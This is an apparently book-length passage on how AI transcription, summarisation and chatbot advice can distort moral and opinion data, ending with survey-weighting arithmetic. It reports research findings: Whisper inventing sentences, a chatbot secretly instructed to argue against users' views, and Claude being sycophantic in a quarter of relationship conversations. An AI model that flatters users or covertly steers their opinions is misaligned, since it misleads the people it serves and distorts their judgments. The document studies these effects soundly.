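Speech recognition can also add whole sentences that nobody said. Whisper, the OpenAI system that Chile's Chamber of Deputies uses, processes up to 30 seconds of sound at a time. It predicts each piece of text from the sound and the text it has already produced. Whisper may produce a plausible sentence even when the sound contains no speech.

In the best-known test, from 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that about 1% of the transcripts, or roughly 130, contained phrases or sentences that appeared nowhere in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or implied a false authority. Inventions were more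 common for speakers who paused for longer.

People often pause before a hard moral judgment, so a silence like Ruth's is a likely place for an invented remark. Other developers have trained systems on Whisper's transcripts, which may pass its faults on to them.

Later tests used audio that contained no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of such inputs. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% for the same model on a different set of sounds, which fell to 27.3% when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than the Whisper model, tested three other companies'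 systems on noise, and they wrote text for 25% to 29% of the files. None of these percentages applies to ordinary recordings, which consist mostly of speech.

Many of the invented phrases are easy to recognise, such as repeated acknowledgements, applause markers and stock subtitle text. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled a list of the most common ones so that software could remove them. Such a filter would miss an invented moral remark and might delete a "thank you" that someone actually said.

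Parliamentary staff in Chile found that Whisper produced high-quality results only if they processed the silences first, according to the IPU's *Transforming Parliaments* (2025). Cutting out silences makes Whisper less likely to add words nobody said, but it also removes the record of how long a speaker hesitated, unless the transcript keeps the original timestamps.

### Accents and dialects

Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems on more than 2,000 matched utterances and found that the word error rate was roughly double for speakers of African American English. The gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases, so it came mainly from how the systems processed the sound rather than from word choice.

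Newer systems make fewer errors overall, but the gap has been hard to close. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, ran five models on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. They studied two features of the dialect, leaving out "is" or "are" (as in "She happy") and shortening the end of a word (as in "tes'" for "test"). Leaving out the verb raised the error rate for the whole utterance, while shortening a word mostly affected the word itself. Larger or better-trained versions of a model had lower error rates but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

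The first feature matters for moral data because "is" and "are" often link a person to a verdict. Someone who says "He wrong for that" has made a complete moral judgment. If the software turns "wrong" into "run" because a verb usually follows "he", the transcript loses the judgment.

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 transcription systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who had learned English as a second language. For each set, it measured the gap in error rates between a standard accent and the accent with the most errors. Averaged over the 16 systems, this gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish compared with southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented compared with mainstream US English. Some of the latest systems still had gaps of about 10 points on scripted sentences and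 20 on unscripted speech. Typical gaps are smaller, because these figures use the worst-transcribed accent in each set.

The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it had widened again by the most recent releases. A new system can also be much worse than an older one for particular speakers. On one list of sentences, the error rate for people whose first language was Nkore, which is spoken in Uganda, was 65 points higher with a Meta system than with the Whisper model released before it. Researchers who update their software halfway through a project could mistake a change like this for a change in what people said.

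Unequal errors can also unbalance a sample that was balanced at recruitment. If researchers discard transcripts that make no sense, they will lose more of the people whose accents the software transcribes badly.

### Human transcribers make unequal errors too

Hiring a person does not guarantee a fair transcript. US court reporters must show 95% or 98% accuracy to qualify, but the tests don't measure how well they transcribe nonstandard dialects. In *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues tested working court reporters in Philadelphia on everyday African American English. According to VICE, 27 reporters each transcribed 83 sentences, recorded by nine speakers, and averaged 82.9% accuracy. Language Magazine reports that 59.5% of the transcribed sentences were accurate and 11% made no sense.

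Some mistakes changed who had done what. One test sentence was "That cop partner been got transferred", where the stressed "been" means the transfer happened a long time ago. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that a court reporter wrote, "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred." Black reporters, who made up about a quarter of the group, made fewer mistakes with grammar.

We can't tell from these figures whether people or software transcribe better, because the studies used different recordings. People who transcribe research interviews also have an advantage over court reporters, because they can replay a difficult sentence or ask a colleague who knows the dialect.

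### Official reports that leave things out

Some transcribers deliberately edit what speakers said. Hansard is the official report of debates in the UK Parliament and many Commonwealth parliaments. Its terms of reference at Westminster date from an 1893 committee, which wanted a full report "though not strictly verbatim", according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader. According to the Parliament of Western Australia's *What is Hansard*, reporters there correct obvious mistakes and cut needless repetition, but should keep anything that adds to the meaning or illustrates the argument. They change a member's words only if the member used them incorrectly.

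These rules would keep Ruth's negation but remove her hesitation. That is reasonable for readers who want to know a member's position. But for someone studying how people reach moral judgments, a restart or a repeated phrase may be the only sign of doubt.

AI now does part of this work in several parliaments. In Barbados, editors correct AI drafts instead of transcribing from scratch, and the parliament cleared almost all of its backlog within ten months. The software also writes public summaries of sessions and improves grammar automatically. Automatic grammar edits can change the meaning of a text, as Abdulhai and colleagues found with essays. The official report could therefore contain AI wording even if a member spoke without notes.

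Fiji's parliament uses one program for live captions and others to help staff transcribe recordings. In Chile, people still have to identify the speakers when members interrupt and talk over one another. Members are least likely to have drafted these exchanges with AI, so mistakes in identifying speakers affect some of the best material. The IPU also warns parliaments about invented text that seems correct, which a tired editor could easily miss.

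Staff at Canada's House of Commons had expected AI to reduce manual work. Frappier and Evraire (2026), in *AI for Parliamentary Transcriptions*, report that first drafts arrive faster but still need a lot of editing. Members mix English and French, and spoken French differs from written French. For example, speakers often drop the negative word "ne", so "on doit plus les aider" can mean "we should help them more" or "we should no longer help them". The pronunciation of "plus" usually shows which is meant, but the spelling is the same.

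The UK House of Commons is moving more slowly. Hood explains in *The record that cannot fail* that its Hansard reporters already use speech recognition and that a trial project is helping with transcription. Hansard's editor is cautious about AI summaries but sees potential in "intelligent editing" of automatic transcripts. If the House adopts such editing, researchers will need to know when it began, because they could otherwise mistake a change in transcript style for a change in how members speak.

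### AI transcripts in court

Since 1 November 2025, courts in the Indian state of Kerala have had to record witness testimony primarily with a speech-to-text tool called Adalat AI. Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool* (2025) explains that judges previously wrote testimony down themselves or had a typist do it, often from the judge's dictation. The new record may therefore be closer to the witness's own words, even with some recognition errors.

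Contractors produce transcripts of Crown Court hearings in England and Wales. *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*, a government press release of April 2026, announced a study of whether the government's own tool, Justice Transcribe, could do this accurately and more cheaply. The Justice AI Unit's *Our Work* describes pilots that use the same tool to turn hearings into structured case notes and summaries, including in the chamber that hears immigration and asylum cases. A case note with no errors can still leave out an asylum seeker's reasons for a choice.

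Errors can also enter before a case reaches court. In *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, Hilborne (2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of these tools is affecting the integrity of documents in family cases. A parent's words to a social worker may be the main evidence of how they justify their conduct, and few parents will have their own recording to check the transcript against.

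### Speakers who vanish from summaries

Many people will read a summary of a debate instead of the transcript. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested how well AI summaries represent each speaker. The study used 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006, a period for which official English translations exist. Five language models produced 2,000 summaries using four methods.

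To score a summary, the researchers had a second model infer from it what each speaker had argued. They then measured how closely this matched the speaker's original words. Three people checked the second model's work for 30 speakers and judged 96% of it accurate.

The summaries generally represented speakers in the middle of a debate worst. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, often left them out. Two versions of Claude represented early speakers best, while a speaker's position made much less difference with GPT-5. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not help. The researchers had more success when a model first extracted the issues, positions, arguments and proposals from each speech, summarised each of these across the debate and then combined the results.

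That method did not remove the other differences. The models represented speakers of less widely used languages less accurately, even when working from the official English translations, so the translations may have lost some of the meaning. The models also covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others, and this was clearest in the Claude models. The summaries disadvantaged the other parties mostly by omitting what they said, rather than by misstating it.

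Common scoring methods can miss errors that reverse a judgment. The researchers invented a debate in which John wants to spend more money on doughnuts and Paul thinks this is a waste. On one widely used measure, where higher is better, a summary that swapped the two men's opinions scored 0.72, while a legitimate paraphrase scored 0.62. When the researchers scored each speaker separately, the swapped version scored 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), by some of the same researchers and a colleague at King's College London, describes another approach.

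Newer models may leave out fewer people when they summarize a debate. But nobody in the debate approves the summary, whereas participants at least voted on the group statements that the Habermas Machine wrote. A researcher who wants to know what members think should read the speeches themselves.

### What to keep with a transcript

Later users can check a transcript for AI's influence only if its makers keep the right records. For Ruth's sentence, these might be:

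| What to keep | Example | What a later user could check |
|---|---|---|
| Original audio | The file, with the time at which she speaks | Whether she said "would" or "wouldn't" |
| Verbatim transcript | Her words with the "um", the restart and "[pause, 4 seconds]" | How firmly she held her view |
| Software details | Name, version, settings and date, and whether it removed silences | Whether a known fault could have affected her words |
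| List of edits | "'Would' changed to 'wouldn't' by a researcher after listening" | Which words a person or an AI changed |
| Note on delivery | "Spoke without notes; no device visible" | Whether she might have read out a prepared text |

The unedited automatic draft is also worth keeping, because comparing it with the corrected version gives an error rate for the project's own speakers. The note on delivery can cover only what someone saw, so finding out whether Ruth had discussed the topic with a chatbot beforehand means asking her.

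Checking everything by ear takes time, and the Courts Service in Ireland wants its staff to check only the passages they rely on. Researchers could likewise check only the moral passages. They would still need to listen to the recording, because searching the transcript for "not" and "n't" can't find a negation that the software dropped. If software also picks out the moral passages, someone should listen to a random sample of the rest to see what it missed.

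The audio is the most valuable item and the hardest to keep, because a voice can identify someone even after researchers remove every name. An archive can reduce the risk by letting approved researchers listen without taking copies. New Law Journal reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, wants courts that use AI transcription to keep their recordings so that people can check the transcripts.

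### Permission to reuse

Parliamentary text is usually the easiest to reuse. The UK Parliament publishes Hansard under the Open Parliament Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt it if they acknowledge the source. Westminster Brief's *Hansard BETA* republishes debates under this licence and adds AI-generated theme tags, with a warning to verify them. A researcher who used the tags to find debates about punishment, for example, would be relying on a model's classification of them. Parliament has separate terms for its video and audio, so permission to reuse the text of a speech may not cover the recording needed to check it.

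Court records are more restricted, even when the public can attend the hearing. Victims in England and Wales have paid hundreds and sometimes thousands of pounds for transcripts. From spring 2027 they will be able to request a judge's sentencing remarks in Crown Court cases for free, but that offer does not extend to researchers. The government also controls bulk access to court data through licences. Parallel Parliament's *Court Reporting Data Debate* (2026) records that in February 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that Courtsdesk, a company that supplied court information to journalists, had clearly breached its agreement.

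Whether interviews can be reused depends largely on what the speakers agreed to, but old recordings can be put to uses that nobody foresaw. For example, Mojarad and Tang tested speech recognition on a collection that includes interviews from Detroit in 1966 and Washington in 1968 and 1969.

Training a model on an interview poses more risk to the interviewee than testing a model with it, because a trained model may reproduce parts of the interview, and its developer can't easily remove one person's words if that person later withdraws. Many older consent forms mention only research and teaching. These forms probably don't cover training a commercial chatbot, so an archive that can still reach the interviewee should ask for permission.

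New consent forms can ask separately about AI transcription, keeping the audio, testing models and training them. The transcription question has to come first, because uploading a recording to an online service may give a company a copy before the interviewee has agreed to anything else. Some people will accept every use except training. If their moral views differ from those of people who accept training, for instance because they care more about privacy or distrust large companies, a model trained only on consenting speakers will learn from a biased sample.

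## Speakers whose opinions were formed with AI

Even a perfect transcript can record an opinion that the speaker formed with a chatbot. Suppose Helen, the retired teacher at the town meeting on euthanasia, had not rehearsed her unscripted speech, and the transcriber got every word right. Her main argument, that patients who fear being a burden may come to feel a duty to die, would still have come from a chatbot.

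A researcher might reject her speech as moral data for the following reasons:

1. Researchers collect moral data to learn something that a model did not supply.
2. The chatbot changed Helen's opinion.
3. Her statement therefore partly returns the model's output to the researchers.

The first claim holds for a company that wants to test a chatbot against human judgment, but not for a pollster who wants to know how the town would vote. The pollster should count Helen's opinion wherever it came from. The second claim is a serious worry for a whole dataset only if many people consult chatbots on moral questions and change their minds as a result.

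### How many people ask

In April 2026, 25% of US adult citizens said they had used AI for advice on a personal matter, and half said they would not consider it, according to YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026). Not all personal matters are moral ones, so the share who have asked AI about right and wrong is probably lower.

A May 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of US adults who use the internet had used chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 26% (about 7% of all US adults who use the internet) had explored their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs with a chatbot, and 11% (about 3%) had explored whom or what to vote for.

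Chat records also suggest that people seldom ask AI for explicitly moral guidance. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified about 6% of a large sample of conversations as requests for personal guidance. More than three-quarters of these were mainly about health, careers, relationships or money, and ethics was one of five smaller categories. But the ethics category may miss some moral questions, such as whether to leave a sick husband, because they can be counted under relationships. Anthropic also notes that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

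### Experiments on changing people's minds

Testing whether chatbots change opinions requires controlling what the chatbot argues. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each participant one of these answers before asking about a runaway trolley that would kill five people. Some participants judged whether to switch the trolley to a track where it would kill one person, and others judged whether to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it.

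In both versions, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority's judgment. Eighty per cent said they would have judged the same without the advice, but the judgments they said they would have made without it still differed according to which advice they had read. The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who correctly recalled the advice and its source, and did not check whether the effect lasted.

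An AI writing assistant can also influence opinions without giving advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Most participants had not noticed any slant. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar effect in two later experiments with 2,582 people, on issues that included the death penalty and voting rights for felons.

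Conversations with AI have larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Leading models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. Models persuaded best when told to provide a lot of information, and less well when told to appeal to the listener's moral values. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so someone who repeats a chatbot's argument may also repeat its mistakes.

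Two experiments from 2026 measured moral judgment directly. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that favoured whatever did the most good overall. In the experiment, 124 people first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again.

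The chatbots had pushed the two groups in opposite directions, and straight after the discussions the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and 0.98 in their concern for consequences. In a second experiment, each chatbot moved its users by about 0.7 or 0.8 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot.

The 274 Americans in the second experiment also rated 11 proposed laws they had not discussed, one of which would legalise euthanasia. Lyu and colleagues found that people who became more attached to rules after talking to the rule-based chatbot tended to be less supportive of almost all the proposals. The other chatbot had no such indirect effect. Helen's opinion of the euthanasia bill might therefore have shifted even if she had only discussed other moral questions.

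Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong speak to a chatbot about misconduct, such as a manager promoting an undeserving relative. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone had rated an act above the middle of a nine-point scale of immorality, and for a stricter view when they had rated it below. Lenient ratings rose by 1.25 points on average and severe ones fell by about 0.5. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how much punishment people wanted.

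### Persuasion in ordinary use

In almost all of these experiments, researchers chose the topic and told the AI which side to take. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 people to use a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

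Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points on the same proposal.

The covert effect was small partly because 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news to encourage one. If the instructions had no effect on those people, the average effect on the rest was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations. This is still about a sixth of the open conversation's effect, although the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade.

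These results suggest that a slanted chatbot has little influence on people who never raise the subject. Someone like Helen, who asks about euthanasia directly, is more open to influence. But her chatbot had no instructions to persuade her, so it probably influenced her less than open persuasion would have.

The table shows how much of the initial effect remained in the experiments that measured it again later. It includes a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues told people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or presented both sides.

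| Experiment | Opinion | Delay | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political issues | One month | 36–42% |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | Three weeks | 60% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Attachment to rules | Two weeks | 59% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Concern for consequences | Two weeks | 74% |
| Teng and colleagues | Immorality of an act | About two weeks | All |

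Participants in the experiments on moral judgment judged the same cases each time, so some may just have remembered their previous answers. None of the experiments in the table followed people for more than about a month, so they don't show whether a conversation with a chatbot still affects people's opinions a year later.

### Is a changed opinion the model's opinion?

Even if a chatbot changed someone's mind, the new opinion may not be the chatbot's. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 83 people discussed an issue with a chatbot that opposed their opinion, supported it or presented both sides. With the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their opinion, but so did 31% with the balanced one, which took no side. That 31% may have changed their minds just because they had thought about the issue for longer.

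Helen's chatbot also gave her arguments on both sides. She picked the one about feeling like a burden, perhaps because of something her husband said before he died, and a researcher can learn something about her from that choice. But she could choose only from the arguments the chatbot gave her. If it left out the suffering of patients who are refused help to die, she may leave it out of her speech too.

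A chatbot can also reinforce an opinion the user already holds. Anthropic's study of personal guidance found that Claude was sycophantic (too quick to agree or praise) in 25% of conversations about relationships. One common pattern was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. A woman who already blames her sister will probably blame her more confidently after such a conversation. A researcher who later interviewed her would be right about whom she blamed but might overestimate how sure she would have been without the chatbot.

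The model's contribution can therefore range from almost nothing to the whole argument, and a transcript of the speech doesn't show how large it was.

### Books, clergy and newspapers

The main reply to the argument is that nobody forms moral opinions alone. Before chatbots existed, people took them from scripture, clergy, novels and newspapers, and researchers didn't discard an interview because the speaker got an idea from a sermon. Members of citizens' assemblies also change their minds after a briefing. On this view, an opinion belongs to anyone who has considered it, can give reasons for it and will stand by it. Helen meets that standard if she can answer a neighbour who says a dying man should be free to spare his family.

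Some experiments support the comparison with human advisers. Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers had about the same effect when they were attributed to a human moral adviser. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, although neither affected every decision.

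However, people can't reflect on an influence they haven't noticed. Most of the participants who said they would have judged the trolley case the same way without advice were probably sincere, but the group's answers show that some were wrong. This is a reason not to rely on speakers' own accounts of where their opinions came from. It doesn't justify treating only AI-influenced opinions as borrowed, because human influence can go unnoticed too. An interviewer can learn more by raising an objection and seeing whether the speaker can answer it.

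The reply shows that Helen's opinion can be her own, but not that it is independent of other people's. If ten people at the meeting learned an argument from the same newspaper, all ten may sincerely believe it, but their agreement is weaker evidence that people would think of it themselves than if each had thought of it separately.

### A thousand advisers or one

This matters more for chatbots than for most advisers because a few models advise so many people. In a Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Copilot.

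In an invented example, 1,000 people rate from 0 to 100 how wrong it was for a man to report his brother for tax fraud. Their average rating would be 60 without advice, but each person first consults an adviser. Half of the available advisers are too strict and raise a person's rating by 10 points, and the other half are too lenient and lower it by 10.

| | Everyone has a different adviser | Everyone has the same adviser |
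|---|---|---|
| People whose rating rises | About 500 | All or none |
| Average rating of 1,000 people | Usually between 59.4 and 60.6 | 70 or 50 |
| Average rating of 10,000 people | Usually between 59.8 and 60.2 | 70 or 50 |

The errors from 1,000 advisers nearly cancel, and they cancel more completely as the sample grows, but if everyone has the same adviser, all their ratings are off in the same direction and adding people doesn't reduce the error.

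A researcher could not detect this shift from the data. Everyone's rating moves by the same amount, so the ratings are as spread out as they would have been without advice. If their standard deviation is 20 points, the researcher would report an average of 70 with a margin of error of about 1.2 points, when the average without the adviser would have been 60.

Real cases should be less extreme. If only a quarter of people consulted the single adviser, the average would move by 2.5 points instead of 10. If everyone consulted one of five equally popular models, each strict or lenient independently of the others, the average would typically be off by just under 4 points. But real models are trained on much of the same text, so they may well err in the same direction.

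Churches and national newspapers also advise millions of people, and researchers who study religious communities already have to allow for this. But a bishop's position on euthanasia is public, and a survey can ask people which church they attend. It is harder to find out which way a chatbot's advice leaned in private conversations, especially as companies replace their models every few months.

A single model may also give different people different advice. ChatGPT gave contradictory answers to the trolley problem in 2022, and a sycophantic chatbot pushes people with opposite opinions in opposite directions. These errors would partly cancel when opinions are averaged, though sycophancy could make people's opinions more extreme.

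Consistent leanings, such as the kinder motives that Wu and Dreher's models attributed to a physician who reported fraud, would not cancel out. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, which examines ChatGPT's moral leanings across versions, argues that any such tendency could systematically affect society's morality because so many people use ChatGPT. People may also keep making a system's errors after they stop using it, as *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found in a simulated medical task.

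### What people think now, and what they would think without AI

Helen's speech is good evidence of what she thinks now. A legislator studying what voters believe, or a sociologist studying which arguments people find convincing in 2026, has no reason to leave it out. If chatbots have made an argument about euthanasia more common, an accurate survey should show the increase.

When a speaker has formed her opinion with AI, her speech is weaker evidence of what she would have thought without it. This matters most to a company that tests or trains a chatbot on people's judgments. If a chatbot had shaped many of those judgments, the company would have much the same problem as with AI-written survey answers.

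The simplest way to identify speakers whose opinions were formed with AI is to ask about their chatbot use. Since people are poor judges of what influenced them, questions about events should work better than "Did AI change your mind?" An interviewer could ask whether the person had discussed the subject with a chatbot, when, what it said and what they thought beforehand. Some people will forget or deny the conversation, so researchers could also ask to see it.

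Researchers could then compare people who had consulted a chatbot with people who hadn't, though the two groups would probably have differed anyway. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 695 US adults in which those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. This seemed to be mainly because they sought moral advice from more sources in general. Religious people are more likely to oppose euthanasia, so chatbot users might oppose it more than non-users even if chatbots had changed nobody's mind.

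Researchers comparing people who use AI with people who never do can adjust for religion, age and education, but not for differences they haven't measured. People who never use AI may also have heard a chatbot's arguments from friends, which would make the two groups look more alike.

Random assignment avoids the problem that AI users and non-users may differ in other ways. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users $40 a week to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. Software blocked access to more than 30 assistants. The longer break made people slightly less lonely. The researchers did not measure moral opinions, but their experiment shows that a similar study could find enough people willing to give up AI.

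A similar study of moral opinions would need to be larger. If giving up AI changed opinions by 0.1 standard deviations, a simple comparison would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Measuring the same people before and after they gave up AI would reduce that number. The results would apply only to people willing to accept money to stop using AI, and Zhao and colleagues excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day.

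In the experiments by Lyu, Teng and their colleagues, AI's effects on moral judgment lasted at least two weeks, so a two-week break from AI would not undo opinions that people had already formed with it. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by holding spoken interviews during the break about a case that became public after it began, such as a crime or a proposed law.

Some of Zhao's participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. An experiment like this would therefore compare people who can ask a chatbot with people who have to ask someone else, not with people who make up their minds alone.

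## Weighing AI influence against unrepresentative samples

AI-written answers can distort a measure of public opinion, but so can recording people who don't represent the public. A researcher who gives up a representative survey for recorded speech, in order to avoid AI writing, may therefore get a less accurate result.

### Two sources with similar errors

In an invented example, a government proposes early release for most prisoners over 75, and 50% of the public supports the policy. A researcher can use either a typed survey or recordings of public meetings.

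The people who answer the survey match the population, but some let a chatbot write their answers, and the chatbot favours the policy 80% of the time. If c is the share of answers that AI wrote, and the people who used it would otherwise have answered like everyone else, the survey shows this percentage in favour:

50 × (1 − c) + 80 × c = 50 + 30c

The error is therefore 30c percentage points. At c = 0.3 the survey shows 59% support, which is 9 points too high.

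Nobody used AI at the public meetings, but people with degrees (group A) were much more likely to speak than people without (group B).

| | Share of population | Share of speakers | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 70% | 65% |
| Group B | 60% | 30% | 40% |

In the population, support is 0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 40 = 50%. In the recordings it is 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 40 = 57.5%, an error of 7.5 points with no AI involved. The survey's error of 30c points is the same size when c = 0.25. If AI wrote less than a quarter of the survey answers, the survey is more accurate than the recordings.

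Real surveys can fall above or below that threshold. Xu and Malkin found rates of suspected AI use of 8% on one platform and 83.7% on another, which would produce errors of 2.4 and 25 points in the example.

The threshold also depends on how often the chatbot favours the policy. If it did so only 60% of the time, the error would be 10c, and AI would have to write three-quarters of the answers before the survey became as inaccurate as the recordings. If it did so 50% of the time, the percentage would be right however many people used it. But the AI-written answers would still give the chatbot's reasons, so AI use matters more to researchers who study reasons than to those who only count supporters.

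A researcher who knew both c, the share of answers written by AI, and the chatbot's leaning could subtract the chatbot's answers: (59 − 0.3 × 80) ÷ 0.7 = 50. In practice both numbers are uncertain. If she thought AI had written 20% of the answers instead of 30%, she would get 53.75%.

### Correcting the mix of speakers

The recordings are easier to correct, provided the researcher knows which group each speaker belongs to. She weights each speaker by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the speakers. The weights are 0.4 ÷ 0.7 = 0.571 for group A and 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 for group B. Among 100 speakers, the 70 from group A then count as 40 people and the 30 from group B count as 60, which brings support back to 50%.

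The cost is that the result now depends heavily on 30 people. A common way to measure this cost, which CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide to statistical software, traces to Leslie Kish's work in 1965, leads to the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

The effective sample size here is 100² ÷ (70 × 0.571² + 30 × 2²) = 10,000 ÷ 142.9 = 70. The 100 weighted speakers provide about as much precision as 70 people chosen at random, and the margin of error grows from about 10 points to about 12. With 1,000 speakers it would grow only from 3.1 to 3.7 points, a small increase compared with the 7.5-point error that weighting removes.

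Weighting reduces the effective sample size much more when a group is severely underrepresented among the speakers. If only 5 of the 100 speakers came from group B, each would need a weight of 12, and the effective sample size would fall to 14.

Recording more meetings without weighting would not reduce the bias, because the extra speakers would be just as unbalanced. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues use another kind of effective sample size that also counts bias, the size of the random sample that would typically be as far from the truth. For a question on which opinion is evenly split, a bias of 7.5 points gives 0.25 ÷ 0.075², or about 44. Even a million unweighted speakers would therefore be no more accurate than a random sample of about 44 people. For the typed survey at c = 0.3, the limit is about 31.

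Bradley and colleagues found a worse case in a real survey of Facebook users. The survey collected about 250,000 responses a week, but in May 2021 it overestimated the share of US adults with at least one Covid-19 vaccination by 17 points. They calculated that its April estimates were no more accurate than those of a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited from a random sample of addresses, was off by about 4 points in May.

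### When weighting fails

Weighting works in the example because the speakers in each group have the same opinions as the people who stayed silent. Suppose instead that speakers are keener on early release than the rest of their group, perhaps because many have a relative in prison. Support is 75% among the graduates who speak and 50% among the non-graduates who speak. Support in the recordings is then 67.5%, and weighting lowers it to 60%. This removes the 7.5 points that came from having too many graduates, but leaves the 10 points that came from supporters in both groups being more likely to speak.

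Weighting can even make a result less accurate. If support were 55% among group A's speakers and 40% among group B's, the recordings would show 50.5%, which is nearly right because two errors happen to cancel. Weighting would correct only one error and give 46%. *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling* (Mercer, 2017) cites a comparison of 17 online samples, 12 of which had larger errors after weighting.

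If nobody from group B spoke, weighting could not correct the sample. The researcher would know that 65% of group A supported the policy but nothing about the other 60% of the population, so true support could be anywhere from 26% to 86%. She could guess that group B agrees with group A, but she could not check this from the recordings.

Mercer lists three conditions a sample must meet to avoid these problems. Researchers must have measured every trait that affects both who takes part and what they think. No kind of person with distinctive opinions can be missing. The sample's mix of relevant traits must also match the population's, after weighting if necessary. A random sample with no refusals meets these conditions on average without anyone having to identify the relevant traits. A collection of recordings meets them only if the researcher has chosen the right traits, and she usually can't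 check whether she has.

### How well weighting works on real samples

Most of the evidence comes from opt-in samples, made up of people who signed themselves up for online surveys. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) compared more than 30,000 interviews from such samples with 24 benchmarks from high-quality US government surveys. The average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting and about 6 with the best weighting method tested.

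The choice of traits mattered more than the choice of method. Adding politics and religion to age, sex, race, education and region cut the average error by a further 1.4 points, while the more complicated methods never improved on the simplest by more than 0.3 points. The extra traits helped most with questions about political engagement, where they and the basic traits together cut the average error from 22.3 points to 10.6. They also changed the results on opinions, lowering measured support for the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, from 51% to 46%.

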